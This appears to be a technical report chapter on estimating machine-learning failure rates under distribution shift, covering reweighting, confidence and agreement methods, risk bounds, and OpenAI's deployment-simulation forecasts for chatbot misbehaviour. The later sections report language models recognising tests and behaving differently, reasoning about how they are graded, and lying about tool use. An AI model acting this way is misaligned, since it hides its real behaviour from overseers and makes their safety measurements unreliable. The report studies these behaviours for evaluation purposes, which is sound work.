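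Each method can miss important failures. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) notes that these failures do not always follow the categories that hospitals record, such as age or sex. Clustering often relies on the network's internal representation of each image. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* points out that training tends to make networks insensitive to irrelevant variation, so this representation may have lost the differences in image quality that the evaluator is trying to find.

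A search through many subgroups will also find some that look worse than they are by chance. If the true miss rate is 7% in each of 50 subgroups and the test has 40 cancers from each, there is about a 63% chance that the model misses at least 7 of 40, or 17.5%, in one or more subgroups. An evaluator who finds a subgroup with a high miss rate this way should confirm it on new cases before reporting its failure rate.

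### Attributing a drop in performance

If a labelled sample shows that a system does worse in use than in testing, the remedy depends on the cause. If the mix of inputs has changed, the system may need more training on the cases that have become common. Training on more of the old data will not help if the relation between inputs and outcomes has changed.

When the cases fall into a few conditions, the evaluator can calculate how much each of the two causes contributes to the gap. Suppose the road-image system fails on 1% of day images both in the test and in use, but fails on 10% of night images in the test and 15% in use. Its operational failure rate is 0.60 × 1% + 0.40 × 15% = 6.6%, compared with 1.45% in the test. Applying the operational mix to the failure rates from the test gives 4.6%. The changed mix therefore accounts for 3.15 percentage points of the gap, and the higher failure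 rate at night accounts for the other 2.

With dozens of features, most combinations contain too few cases for this. Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, use a domain classifier to make the comparison on inputs that are common in both settings. Their method needs labelled cases from each, but fewer from operation than it would take to train a new model. With equal numbers of test and operational cases, it works as follows:

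1. Train a classifier to estimate c, the probability that an input comes from operation.
2. Weight each test case by c and each operational case by 1 − c. Both weighted sets then have the same mix of inputs, called the shared distribution, in which inputs that are rare in either setting count for little.
3. Calculate the average loss on the test cases, the weighted test cases, the weighted operational cases and the operational cases.
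4. Take the difference between each average and the next.

For the road images, c is 0.39 by day and 0.89 at night, and the four averages are 1.45%, 1.97%, 2.51% and 6.60%. The rise from 1.45% to 1.97% comes from giving more weight to night images, which are harder. The rise from 1.97% to 2.51% comes from the changed relation, because both averages use the same mix of inputs. The rise from 2.51% to 6.60% comes from inputs that are common in operation but rare in the test.

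This calculation attributes only 0.54 points to the changed relation, while the simpler one gave 2 points. Both are correct, but they use different mixes of images. Night images make up 11% of the shared distribution and 40% of those in operation, so the extra failures at night have less weight in the shared distribution. An evaluator who wants to know how many failures a repair would prevent should use the operational mix wherever there is enough data.

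Cai and colleagues tried the method on models that predict employment from census data and models that classify land use from satellite images. The table divides the loss of accuracy, in percentage points, among the three steps.

| Change of setting | More weight on shared inputs | Changed relation | Inputs rare or absent in the first setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| West Virginia to Maryland | 0.78 | 6.29 | 1.35 |
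| People aged 25 or under to all ages | 0.23 | −0.01 | 17.21 |
| Mostly people aged 25 or under to all ages | 2.03 | 0.27 | 5.15 |
| Older to newer satellite images, standard training | 2.82 | −0.04 | 4.62 |
| Older to newer satellite images, training to hide the shift | 0.25 | 5.29 | 1.49 |

In the Maryland case, about three-quarters of the loss came from a changed relation between the recorded features and employment. Cai and colleagues deliberately left education out of the data. People in Maryland tend to be more educated than people in West Virginia, so people with the same recorded features had different chances of being employed in the two states. Adding education to the inputs and retraining on West Virginia data raised accuracy in Maryland from 61% to 70%. An apparent change in the relation can therefore come from a change in an unrecorded input, just as rain could explain a higher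 failure rate at night.

The two age examples needed different remedies. In one, the first setting contained nobody over 25, and training on new data from all ages raised accuracy on the general population from 66% to 73%. In the other, the first setting contained some older people, and giving them more weight in training was enough to raise accuracy from 69% to 80%. The largest loss was in the last column in both examples, so the evaluator also has to check whether the affected group is absent from the original data or only rare.

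The satellite models give a further reason not to rely on a network's internal representation to detect shifts. Cai and colleagues compared standard training with a method that encourages the network to represent old and new images so similarly that a classifier cannot tell them apart. The method greatly reduced the part of the performance loss that they attributed to changed inputs. But images with the same representation now had different correct answers in the two periods, and the total loss was about 7 points with either method. Comparing these representations could therefore have revealed little of the problem.

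The method works only for measures that are averages over individual cases. AUC depends on comparisons between pairs of patients, so the method could not directly divide the gap between Epic's figures and Michigan's. The method also needs some overlap between the two settings. If fog occurs only in operation, its whole effect falls in the last column, and nobody can tell from the test results whether the system always handled fog badly or whether something else changed too.

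## Correcting or bounding the result when test cases do not match use

If the test cases differ from real ones, the best remedy is usually to test the system again on a random sample of real use. When that takes too long or costs too much, the evaluator can adjust the existing result. If they know how common each type of case is in real use, they can calculate a corrected failure rate. If they have only unlabelled inputs, they must rely on indirect signs of failure. If they can only put an upper limit on how much real use differs from the test set, they can still calculate how high the failure rate could be.

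### Reweighting when the mix is known

Suppose a test set has 950 road images taken by day and 50 taken at night, but 40% of operational images are taken at night. Each night image gets a weight of 8 and each day image 0.63, the density ratios calculated earlier. The effective sample size under these weights is 1,000²/3,579, so the 1,000 images carry as much information as about 279 equally weighted ones.

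Even 279 is too optimistic here, because the formula assumes that results vary equally by day and by night. The system fails on 1% of day images and 10% of night images, so the typical chance error in the corrected failure rate is:

√(0.6² × 0.01 × 0.99/950 + 0.4² × 0.10 × 0.90/50) = 1.7 percentage points

A random sample of only 150 operational images would be as precise. Almost all of the error comes from the 50 night images. Testing 50 more night images would reduce the error to 1.2 points, while testing 950 more day images would leave it at 1.7.

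Wiesbrock recommends the same reweighting when existing test cases don't follow the modelled distribution. Wiesbrock's formula for the number of tests gives about 7,700 random operational cases for estimating a failure rate of 0.05% to within 0.05 percentage points. If 1,000 existing cases give an estimate only as precise as 279 random ones would, the evaluator needs about 27,500 cases like the existing ones.

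### Estimating the weights

When inputs have dozens of features, there are too many combinations to count, but a domain classifier can estimate the density ratio. If the evaluator trains the classifier on equal numbers of test and operational inputs, and it assigns an input a probability c of coming from operation, the estimated ratio is c/(1 − c). For night images, c is 8/9, so the ratio is 8.

Small errors in c matter most when c is close to 1. If the classifier put c at 0.95 for night images, each would get a weight of 19, and the corrected failure rate would be 10.1% instead of 4.6%. Dividing by the total weight instead of the number of cases would lower this to 6.5%, which is still too high. Using fewer features can help. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) describes a method that estimates weights only from groupings of the data that are relevant to the loss.

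According to the same paper, researchers have mostly studied such estimates under strong assumptions about where the change originates. In real use, changes can overlap, as when a hospital starts admitting older patients in the same month that its laboratory starts reporting a result in different units. Reweighting could correct for the older patients, but it would treat the altered readings as if they came from unusual patients.

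Missing outcomes need a separate correction. Suppose half of a lender's past applicants were salaried and half self-employed, and the lender approved 80% of the salaried and 20% of the self-employed. Its model wrongly predicts repayment for 5% of salaried applicants and 20% of self-employed ones. The lender knows outcomes only for approved applicants, and among them the error rate is 8%. In a new city where 70% of applicants are self-employed, the rate among all applicants would be 15.5%. To estimate that rate from the old cases, the lender has to weight each case by its density ratio divided by the applicant's chance of approval. The weights are 0.6/0.8 = 0.75 for salaried applicants and 1.4/0.2 = 7 for self-employed ones.

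*Beyond the Training Distribution* (Ulichney and Coston, 2026) combines these two corrections and adds a third for errors in its intermediate estimates. On intensive-care records, the combined method's estimates followed the true risk more closely than those of methods that dealt with only one of the problems. The method assumes that only recorded features affected which people's outcomes became known. If loan officers also rejected applicants because of impressions they never recorded, the weights would be wrong.

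### Correcting for changed outcome frequencies

When the frequency of outcomes has changed, the evaluator can often estimate the new frequency without labels. The diagnostic model from the earlier example flags 90% of sick patients and 2% of healthy ones. If a share s of a clinic's patients are sick, then:

share flagged = 0.90 × s + 0.02 × (1 − s)

If the model flags 6.4% of the clinic's patients, the estimated share of patients who are sick is 5%, which gives the same failure rate of 2.4% as before. With 500 patients, chance typically shifts this estimate by about 1.2 percentage points. Errors in the model's measured rates also affect it. If the model actually flags 3% of healthy patients, only 3.9% of the clinic's patients are sick.

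This calculation assumes that sick patients in the clinic look like sick patients in the test. Suppose instead that the inputs have shifted, that the flag sums up everything recorded about a patient, and that flagged and unflagged patients are each as likely to be sick in the clinic as in the test. Half of the test patients were sick, so 1 in 46 flagged patients was healthy and 5 in 54 unflagged patients were sick. The clinic's failure rate is then 0.064 × 2.2% + 0.936 × 9.3% = 8.8%. The same test results and unlabelled data are therefore consistent with a failure rate of either 2.4% or 8.8%.

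Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) prove in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* that perfect knowledge of the input distributions in testing and in operation is not enough to work out an arbitrary classifier's accuracy in operation. Doing so also requires assumptions strong enough to determine how likely each outcome is for each input.

### Adding a few labels to cheap signals

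A small random sample of labelled operational cases avoids that problem, and signals that are easier to obtain than labels can make the resulting estimate more precise. *Conditional Evaluation of Language Models with Cheap Auxiliary Signals* (Zhang, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) develops such a method for evaluating language models.

Suppose an operator has a log of 1,000 replies. Experts grade a random 100 and find 6 failures. A language model judges all 1,000 and flags 10% of the graded replies but only 8% of the whole log, so the graded sample probably contains slightly more bad replies than the log does. Of the 10 flagged replies in the sample, 5 were failures, compared with 1 of the other 90. A flag therefore goes with a failure rate about 49 points higher, and the adjusted estimate is:

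6% − 0.49 × (10% − 8%) = 5.0%

The judge doesn't have to be accurate, because if it flags too many replies, it does so in both the sample and the log, and the excess cancels out.

If the experts label a share π of the cases and the signals explain a share R² of the variation in the results, the adjustment has the same effect as multiplying the number of labels by 1/(1 − (1 − π)R²). With 10% of the cases labelled and half the variation explained, this is equivalent to having about 1.8 times as many labels.

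Zhang and colleagues tested the method on three models and eight sets of 500 questions, with labels for 50, 100 or 200 questions in each set. They estimated how accuracy varied with features such as difficulty or question length. On average, the mean squared error was 5.5 times lower than with the labels alone. However, they measured this error against the results for the same 500 questions. For a wider range of similar questions, the formula limits the gain to 1/π, where π is the share of questions labelled, so 200 labels can reduce the error by a factor of at most 2.5.

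They also derived a version that reweights the cases to match deployment, but did not test it. Its guarantee requires the density ratios to be known and to have an upper limit. If failures are so rare that none of the labelled replies is one, the data show no relation between flags and failures, so the adjustment disappears and the estimate is zero.

### Predicting accuracy from the model's confidence

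Without any operational labels, an evaluator can estimate accuracy from the model's confidence, which is the probability it assigns to its own answer. If the model is well calibrated, its answers with 90% confidence are right 90% of the time, and its average confidence equals its accuracy. But calibration often fails after the data shift. *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough* (2026) cites findings that calibration deteriorates even where accuracy is partly preserved, and that accuracy estimates based on confidence become less reliable.

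Garg and colleagues propose a method that doesn't require the confidence levels to be correct:

1. On labelled test cases, find the cut-off below which the share of cases equals the failure rate.
2. Use the share of operational inputs below the same cut-off as the estimated operational failure rate.

If a classifier fails on 50 of 1,000 test images, the confidence cut-off is set so that 50 test images fall below it. In this example, the cut-off is 0.62. If 120 of 1,000 operational images fall below 0.62, the estimated failure rate in use is 12%. The test images below the cut-off need not be the ones the classifier got wrong, because only the totals have to match.

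The best variant's estimates were off by an average of 0.8 percentage points on new versions of ImageNet and other natural changes to it, compared with about 6 for earlier methods. The errors were much larger when the images came from subgroups absent from training, such as new breeds of an animal that was in the training data.

| Image collection | Average error, familiar subgroups | Average error, new subgroups |
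|---|---|---|
| Entity-13 | 4.2 points | 6.6 points |
| Living-17 | 4.2 points | 11.4 points |
| Entity-30 | 7.6 points | 10.6 points |
| Nonliving-26 | 10.3 points | 18.3 points |

An evaluator most needs a warning when new subgroups appear. And even an error of 0.8 percentage points is too large to check a claim that a system fails in at most 0.3% of uses.

Other researchers have tried to improve on a single cut-off. Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models*, calibrate the confidence separately for each class, so that common classes don't determine the correction for rare ones. *Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments* (2026) compares a detector's outputs with the outcome frequencies in its training data. Its estimates did not become clearly less accurate as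 the outputs shifted, but a real change in how often targets appear could look like a change in the error rate.

*Learning to Evaluate* (2026) trains a separate model to predict accuracy from measures of shift, using past cases where the accuracy was known, but the next shift may be of a different kind. Garg and colleagues fitted a simpler predictor of this type to shifts within familiar subgroups and applied it to new subgroups. Fitting reduced its average error from 24 points to 13, but their cut-off had an error of 10 without any fitting.

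### Predicting accuracy from agreement between models

Models that give the same answer may all be right, so a drop in agreement suggests a drop in accuracy. *Agreement-on-the-Line* (Baek, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) reports a more precise relation. It plots the accuracy of many neural networks on a familiar data set against their accuracy on a shifted one, using a scale that stretches values near 0% and 100%. The points often lie close to a straight line. When they do, the agreement between pairs of networks, plotted the same way, follows nearly the same line.

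An evaluator can measure agreement without labels, fit the line to it, and use the line to estimate operational accuracy from test accuracy. The line is fitted on the probit scale, which converts a percentage into the corresponding point on a standard normal distribution, so 95% becomes 1.645. For the rebuilt CIFAR-10 test set, the agreement line had a slope of 0.857 and an intercept of −0.205. For a network with 95% test accuracy, this line gives 0.857 × 1.645 − 0.205 = 1.205, which converts back to an estimated accuracy of 88.6%. The line fitted to actual accuracy gives 87.9%.

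A refined version of the method had average errors of 0.3 to 2.1 points on seven of the eight shifts where the line held. It can also work with copies of a single network saved at different stages of training, with slightly larger errors. On images of cancer tissue and photographs from wildlife cameras, where the points did not lie on a line, the average error was about 5 points.

Baek and colleagues treat the straightness of the agreement line as a check that needs no labels. This is an advantage over confidence methods, but a straight line doesn't guarantee a good estimate. On the eighth shift, a second rebuilt set called CIFAR-10.2, the agreement line fitted almost perfectly but differed from the accuracy line. For a network with 95% test accuracy, the agreement line predicts 87.6% accuracy on CIFAR-10.2, while the accuracy line gives 83.6%. An evaluator would have expected a failure rate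 of 12.4% instead of 16.4%, and the check would not have revealed the error.

Confidence and agreement depend only on the inputs, so neither can reveal a change in how inputs relate to outcomes, as happens when a new kind of post is banned. Garg and colleagues proved that no method works for every shift.

### Limiting how much more common a case can become

An evaluator who can't estimate the operational mix may still be able to limit how far it differs from the test. Let G be the largest density ratio, so that no case is more than G times as common in use as in the test. If the loss on each case stays the same, then:

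operational risk = Σ p(z) × [q(z)/p(z)] × ℓ(z) ≤ G × Σ p(z) ℓ(z) = G × test risk

The risk reaches this limit only if every case that causes a loss becomes G times as common. An upper confidence bound on the test risk can also be multiplied by G.

Bishop and Povyakalo (2016), in *Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand*, worked out the consequences of a mismatch between tests and use for nuclear protection systems, which shut down a reactor in an emergency. The system at Britain's Sizewell B power station had to pass 5,000 simulated emergencies to support a claim of at most one failure per 1,000 emergencies. Such a claim normally requires each kind of emergency to be as common in the tests as in operation.

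The road images can illustrate their bound for tests without a failure. Suppose the system passes on all 950 day images and all 50 night images. If 40% of operational images come at night, the evaluator could keep all 50 night images and only 75 day images to get a test of 125 with the right mix. Its bound is 3/125 = 2.4%, 8 times the original 0.3%. If the system also passed on another 350 night images, the bound would stay at 0.3% for any share of night images up to 40%.

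Bishop and Povyakalo give an example with 3,000 tests, of which only 6 cover the rarest kind of demand. If that kind could be 10 percentage points more common than in the tests, the bound rises from 0.1% to 5.1%. The simple formula behind the 5.1% is too cautious when a kind has very few tests, and an exact calculation gives 4.0%. Adding 300 tests of the rarest kind limits the rise to a factor of 2.3, even if a different kind becomes 10 points more common. Adding 300 tests of each of the five kinds prevents any rise.

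If the evaluator knows only that no kind of case will make up more than a share s of use, each kind needs about 3s/r tests without a failure to support a failure rate of at most r at 95% confidence. With ten kinds, a maximum share of 50% and a target of 0.1%, that is 1,500 tests of each kind and 15,000 in total, compared with 3,000 when the mix is known. *Collective Risk Minimization via a Bayesian Model for Statistical Software Testing* (2020) instead describes monitoring the mix in use and recalculating the risk when the mix changes. Testers can then continue until the risk returns to its earlier level, however many tests that takes, or lower it as far as a fixed number of tests allows.

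*Rescaling Reliability Bounds for a New Operational Profile* (Bishop, 2002) adjusts the reliability bound for conventional software by how often each part of the program runs under the new conditions. In some cases, this gives a bound that holds for any change in use. The method is less useful for a typical neural network, which runs the same code on every image.

### Limiting the overall distance

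Other bounds limit a total distance between the distributions instead of the largest ratio. The total-variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any set of cases. The cases on which the system fails are one such set, so:

operational failure rate ≤ test failure rate + total-variation distance

A distance of 1% could therefore raise a failure rate from 0.3% to 1.3%. In the road-image example, the share of night images rises from 5% to 40%, so the distance is 35%, and the bound on the failure rate is 36%.

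The Kullback–Leibler divergence averages the logarithm of the density ratio over operation:

D = Σ q(z) ln[q(z)/p(z)]

With natural logarithms its unit is the nat. Sorting all cases into failures and passes can't increase the divergence, so a test failure rate r and an operational failure rate s must satisfy:

s ln(s/r) + (1 − s) ln[(1 − s)/(1 − r)] ≤ D

If r is 0.3% and D is 0.01 nats, the largest possible s is about 1.4%. Even a divergence this small allows the failure rate to more than quadruple, because the whole shift could fall on the cases where the system fails. A rise in the share of night images from 5% to 8.4% is enough to produce a divergence of 0.01 nats.

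Both G and the divergence are infinite if real use includes any kind of case that the test could never include. The total-variation distance stays finite, and a new kind of case that makes up 1% of use adds only 1 percentage point to it.

### Finding the worst subpopulation

The bounds so far do not use the test results on where the system fails. Li, Namkoong and Xia (2024) use these results in *Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations*. They choose a set of attributes, such as age and race, and a minimum size α, such as 20% of the test distribution. They then look for the subpopulation of at least that size with the highest expected loss. The attributes can combine in any way, so nobody has to name the vulnerable groups in advance.

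The answer turns out to be an average over the tail. Sort the cases by the expected loss for their attributes, and average the worst share α. In the road-image example, with time of day as the only attribute, the worst eighth of the distribution consists of all the night images (5%) and some of the day images (7.5%). Its failure rate is:

(5% × 10% + 7.5% × 1%) / 12.5% = 4.6%

A case can be at most 1/α times as common in a subpopulation of size α as in the full population, so a size of one eighth corresponds to G = 8. The result equals the true operational risk because the worst mix that G = 8 allows has 40% night images, the same share as in operation.

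| What the evaluator knows, besides the test risk of 1.45% | Bound on the operational failure rate |
|---|---|
| G = 8, and the failure rates by day and night | 4.6% |
| G = 8 | 11.6% |
| Kullback–Leibler divergence of 0.56 nats | 27% |
| Total-variation distance of 35% | 36% |

An evaluator who can't choose α can instead set the highest acceptable failure rate and find the smallest subpopulation size at which the system still meets it. With a limit of 5%, that size here is 11.25% of the test distribution, so every subpopulation defined by time of day that is at least that large has a failure rate of 5% or less.

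With many attributes, the expected loss for each combination is unknown. Li, Namkoong and Xia use part of the data to train a model that predicts this loss, and the rest to calculate the tail average. They then correct for the difference between predicted and actual losses in the tail. In data on doses of the blood thinner warfarin, errors varied much more between groups defined by both age and race than between groups defined by either alone. For these data, they suggest setting α to 5%, the share of the smallest racial group among patients aged 50 or over.

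The choice of attributes determines which shifts the result covers. Sorting only by time of day ignores a change in the weather. If the attributes include everything, even the outcome, the worst subpopulation contains as many failures as its size allows, and the bound becomes G times the test risk again. Risk is also hard to measure in small groups with few failures. *A comparison of approaches to improve worst-case predictive model performance* (2021) reports that its results for patient subgroups were imprecise for this reason. If the test had no failures, there is nothing to sort by, so the evaluator has to use G instead.

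### The domain-adaptation bound

Ben-David and colleagues gave one of the first bounds for models that move from one setting to another in 2006. It applies to a class of models, such as all networks with a certain design. A common version is:

operational failure rate ≤ test failure rate + d + λ

Here d is the most that the rate of disagreement between any two models in the class changes from test to operation, and λ is the lowest sum of test and operational failure rates that any single model in the class can achieve.

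The bound follows from comparing the system with the model that has that lowest total, called the reference model here. In operation, the system can fail only if it disagrees with the reference model or the reference model fails too. Their rate of disagreement is at most d higher in operation than in the test, where it is at most the sum of their failure rates. Adding d, those two failure rates and the reference model's failure rate in operation gives the bound.

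The formula is appealing because an evaluator can, in principle, estimate d from unlabelled inputs. But a flexible class almost always includes two models whose outputs differ only on night images, so d is at least 35 points in the road-image example. If the class can distinguish test images from operational ones by their file format, d is close to 100 points. Estimating λ requires labels from operation. In the banned-posts example, every model is wrong about the affected 2% either before or after the ban, so λ is at least 2%, but an evaluator could not discover this from unlabelled data.

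Baek and colleagues report that bounds of this kind become looser as the shift grows and don't match observed trends. This happens because the bounds must cover every shift of a given size, including ones that affect only the failures. Such bounds can show which quantities matter when a model changes setting, but they rarely give a usable failure rate.

### Combining the allowances

A claim about operational risk often needs several of these allowances at once. For example, a system might pass all 1,000 independent tests, while tested kinds of case are up to five times as common in use as in the test and untested kinds make up 1% of use.

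1. The tests give a 95% upper confidence bound of 0.3% on the test failure rate.
2. Multiplying by G = 5 gives 1.5% for the kinds of case that the test could include.
3. Assuming that the system always fails on unseen kinds gives 0.99 × 1.5% + 1% ≈ 2.5%.

The final figure is more than eight times the one from the tests alone. The mismatch in frequencies adds 1.2 points, and the unseen kinds of cases add 1 point. The table shows what would happen if the evaluator improved one part of the evidence at a time.

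| Change | Combined bound |
|---|---|
| None | 2.5% |
| 10,000 tests without a failure instead of 1,000 | 1.1% |
| G = 2 instead of 5 | 1.6% |
| Unseen mass of 0.1% instead of 1% | 1.6% |
| All three | 0.16% |

Running ten times as many tests helps most at first, because G multiplies the bound from the tests. After 10,000 tests, nearly nine-tenths of the remaining 1.1% comes from the unseen kinds of case, so further tests of familiar cases would have almost no effect. The evaluator would do better to look for and test the unseen kinds.

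This example treats G and the unseen mass as known. If the evaluator estimates them, the estimates can be wrong, and by the union bound, two 95% bounds together guarantee only 90% confidence. To keep 95% confidence overall, the evaluator can allow each bound a 2.5% chance of error. The bound from 1,000 clean tests then rises to 0.37%. If 4 of 1,000 fresh operational cases belong to kinds missing from the test, the 97.5% upper bound on the unseen mass is about 1.0%. With G = 5, the combined bound is about 2.8%.

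The split need not be equal. Allowing a 4% chance of error for the failure rate and 1% for the unseen mass gives a bound slightly under 2.8%, so there is little to gain from optimizing it. The evaluator should choose the split before seeing the results, since trying several and reporting the lowest bound would raise the chance of error above 5%. If G also comes from data, it needs a share of the 5%.

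### If nobody can know G

G is a guess, because it has to cover every kind of case that affects failures, including combinations that nobody has thought to count. Night images might be only twice as common in use as in the test, while images of wet roads at night with oncoming headlights are thirty times as common. The evaluator can use logs to find the largest ratio among the conditions they measured, but not among the others. For very rare conditions, even the measured ratio is unreliable because it depends on a handful of cases.

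The usual reply is that the evaluator doesn't need to know G and can instead vary it to find where the claim stops holding. With 1,000 clean tests and an unseen mass of 1%, a claim that the failure rate is at most 2% holds up to a G of about 3.4, and a claim of at most 5% holds up to about 13. If 5% of the test images were taken at night, the 2% claim becomes doubtful once night images exceed about 17% of use. An operator who knows the customers can judge whether that is likely much more easily than they can estimate G.

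Finding the breaking point works well when the mix of ordinary uses changes gradually and someone understands what drives the change. The operator also learns which condition to monitor and where extra tests would help. The method works less well for unrecorded conditions, because the breaking point is useful only to someone who can judge how close operation might come to it.

The reply fails for deliberate misuse. A prompt that makes up one in a million ordinary queries can make up every query from an attacker who knows it works, so the ratio G reaches a million. No plausible number of clean tests on ordinary queries could support a useful bound at that value, so the evaluator has to measure the success rate of attacks separately. The calculation also does not cover changes in the relation between inputs and outcomes, because the system could then start to fail on cases that have not become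 more common.

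## Replaying recent conversations to predict a language model's failures

A company that runs a chatbot has records of what people ask it. Before releasing a new model, the company can take a random sample of recent conversations and see how the new model would reply. The test cases then come from a distribution close to the operational one, so the company has less need to estimate density ratios or guess a limit on them. OpenAI calls this method deployment simulation and uses it to forecast how often its new models will misbehave.

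### Why prompts chosen to provoke failures give no rate

Developers usually test a language model on prompts that they wrote or selected because they expect trouble. OpenAI's "challenging prompts", for example, come from real conversations in which earlier models gave poor replies. According to OpenAI's safety report, the *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), the model gave an unacceptable reply to 17.8% of the challenging prompts about harassment. That is more than 300 times the rate OpenAI estimated for ordinary conversations, where about 0.056% of the model's replies would break its harassment policy.

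Dividing every result by 300 would not give the right rates, because the ratio between test and real-world failure rates varies by type of failure. GPT-5.4 failed on 16.9% of challenging prompts about graphic violence and 6.7% of those about sexual content, but in actual use, failures involving sexual content were eight times as common as those involving violence (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026, *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*). As with other hand-picked hard cases, nobody knows how likely each prompt was to be chosen for the test.

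Such prompts still help compare models on difficult requests. For example, OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra responds more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol to challenging requests, both from real use and from people trying to provoke failures.

### Why it matters if a model recognises a test

A language model may also behave differently when it recognises a test. Suppose a model fails in 0.1% of the cases it classifies as tests and 1% of all others. If it classifies 99% of test cases and 5% of real cases as tests, its failure rate is 0.109% in the test and 0.955% in use. Running more tests of the same kind would not reduce this difference.

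In *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025), OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, describe training two models not to withhold or distort information relevant to a task. The measured rate of this behaviour fell from 13% to 0.4% in one model and from 8.7% to 0.3% in the other. But OpenAI warns that the models may also have become better at recognising tests, so the improvement in real use could be smaller.

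*Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) reports that models' awareness of being tested has already influenced some evaluation results. OpenAI defines metagaming as reasoning about how someone grades, rewards or supervises a task, rather than about the task itself. It became more common during some of the training meant to make OpenAI's o3 and later models more capable.

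OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes a study in which models with high rates of metagaming respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. OpenAI's experiments suggest that this is partly because of what a model thinks the test is for. A model that thinks it has to show persistence, for example, might ignore a warning that it would respect in real work. Test results can therefore be too low as well as too high, even though one might expect a model to behave better when it thinks it is being tested. Models that did better in the tests still tended to do better in use, so the tests were still useful for comparing models.

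### How deployment simulation works

1. Choose user messages uniformly at random from recent conversations with the current model. Keep each conversation up to and including the chosen message, and delete the rest.
2. Have the new model write the next reply, under conditions as close as possible to real use.
3. Run an automated audit of the new replies to look for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has been tracking.
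4. Add any new kinds to the list, then fix the instructions for the language models that grade the replies. The share of replies that a grader flags is the forecast for that kind of misbehaviour.
5. After release, apply the same graders to real conversations with the new model and compare the results with the forecasts.

The method assesses the new model one reply at a time. The earlier replies in each conversation come from the old model, and no user responds to the new one, so the method cannot capture how people and the new model adapt to each other over a conversation. In preliminary experiments, Williams and colleagues found that simulating several turns did not meaningfully improve their estimates.

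### The forecasts for GPT-5.4

Williams and colleagues at OpenAI analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. About 700,000 were with GPT-5.4, and about 200,000 each were with GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. They tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour, including hateful content, help with violent crime and lies about the use of tools.

The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective. For GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues registered forecasts on 6 March 2026, before the model's release. They then made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on 20 April, after the release but before anyone on the team had looked at the outcomes. The main results use the later forecasts. OpenAI's summary, *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), calls these forecasts pre-registered without mentioning the revision.

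The table shows six of the 20 results, as failures per 100,000 replies.

| Misbehaviour | GPT-5.2 in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

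Calculator hacking is when a model uses a web browser as a calculator but behaves as if it had searched for something. The forecast was 21 times too low, and Williams and colleagues acknowledge that errors of this size limit how much anyone can rely on the method in its current form.

Deployment simulation did better at predicting whether a behaviour would become more or less common. For prohibited content whose real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, it predicted the direction correctly in 12 of 13 cases (92%), compared with 7 of the same 13 (54%) for challenging prompts. Only four of these cases come from the blind forecasts for GPT-5.4. Three of the six errors for challenging prompts concerned extremism, where no model had failed on any prompt, so the prompts could not predict a change. Without those three cases, deployment simulation was right in 9 of 10 and challenging prompts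 in 7 of 10. Among all tracked behaviours that changed this much, including those without challenging prompts, deployment simulation was right 84% of the time.

Across all three releases, the correlation between forecast and actual rates was 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. Forecasts can achieve a high correlation without predicting how rates will change between releases, because some kinds of misbehaviour are always much more common than others. For GPT-5.4, the published figures give a correlation of about 0.88 for deployment simulation and 0.87 for assuming that GPT-5.2's rates would continue. Both sets of forecasts were typically wrong by a factor of about 1.5.

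Williams and colleagues had predicted that deployment simulation would be more accurate than assuming unchanged rates, but the results did not support this (p = 0.66). The simulation was more accurate for 11 of the 20 behaviours. They scored each forecast by the logarithm of the probability it gave to the observed number of failures, and a few behaviours dominated the total. The simulation gained from correctly forecasting that lies about tools would triple, but lost slightly more from wrongly forecasting that fabricated facts would halve, so the overall result depended mostly on the error about calculator hacking.

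Deployment simulation came closer to the real rate than a forecast of no change did for 8 of the 11 behaviours whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but for only 3 of the other 9. By definition, a forecast of no change is wrong by at least that factor for all 11, and a developer doesn't know in advance which behaviours will change, so these results don't show that simulation is more accurate whenever accuracy matters most.

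Williams and colleagues converted results on challenging prompts into rates by fitting a line for each kind of content to the results of three earlier models. Deployment simulation was more accurate than this method for 6 of 9 kinds (p = 0.047). The p-value was 0.006 before they corrected a mistake that made the challenging prompts look like worse predictors. Because they made the correction after seeing the outcomes, they do not treat the result as confirming their hypothesis. Three models are also very few for fitting a line, so a better conversion might have narrowed the gap.

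### Separating the two sources of error

A forecast can be wrong because people's conversations have changed or because the replay differs from real use. To separate these causes, Williams and colleagues also had GPT-5.4 replay its own conversations. If R is the failure rate in that second replay, then:

forecast ÷ real rate = (forecast ÷ R) × (R ÷ real rate)

The first factor compares the same model's replays of old and new conversations, so it measures the effect of changes in the conversations. The second compares a model's replay with real use of the same model, so it measures the effect of the replay environment. The two factors can offset each other, as can the parts of the gap between test and use.

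The replay environment caused most of the largest errors. Without it, no forecast for GPT-5.4 would have been off by more than a factor of about 2.5, so it must account for at least a factor of 8 in the 21-fold error on calculator hacking. Williams and colleagues suspect the main cause was a difference between the software that generated the replayed replies and the software that runs ChatGPT. They say they have since addressed this difference.

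That is encouraging, because a developer can improve the replay software but can't control what people will ask. However, the factor of 2.5 comes from one change between two similar models. Failure rates also varied while a single model was in use, and for a typical behaviour this variation was larger than the change from one model to the next. Using only the most recent conversations might therefore improve the forecasts. But OpenAI also changed its models' standing instructions during these periods, which could explain some of the variation.

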